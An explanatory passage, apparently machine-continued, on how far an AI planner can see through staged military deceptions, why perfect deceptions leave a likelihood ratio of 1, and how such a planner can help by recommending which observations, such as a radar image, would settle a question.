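Reasoning cannot distinguish between two situations that produce identical evidence. If the trucks, the video and the radio traffic would look exactly the same whether the brigade had moved or the commanders had staged the move, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a planner that began with a 5% estimate of an attack should still have a 5% estimate. A more capable planner would avoid raising the estimate by mistake, as a weaker one might, but it still could not determine where the brigade was.

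Few deceptions are that perfect, and a more capable planner would make them harder to carry out. To fool it, the commanders might have to match food deliveries, phone traffic and railway timetables to the false story. At some point they would have to move a large part of the brigade, which would make the story partly true. The commanders might also have a more capable AI of their own, which could search the false story for contradictions before they released it. This would help them much more with forging documents and pictures than with fooling sensors they could not reach.

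A more capable AI planner may help most by choosing what to observe next. It could tell the commander that the existing reports cannot settle the question, but that a radar image of the barracks within six hours probably would. If cloud, distance or secrecy ruled out every useful observation, it could say so and recommend precautions that make sense either way.

Some questions cannot be answered even with the best sensors, because the answer does not exist yet. If the neighbouring government has loaded its ships but not yet decided whether to invade, the planner can only estimate what it is likely to do.
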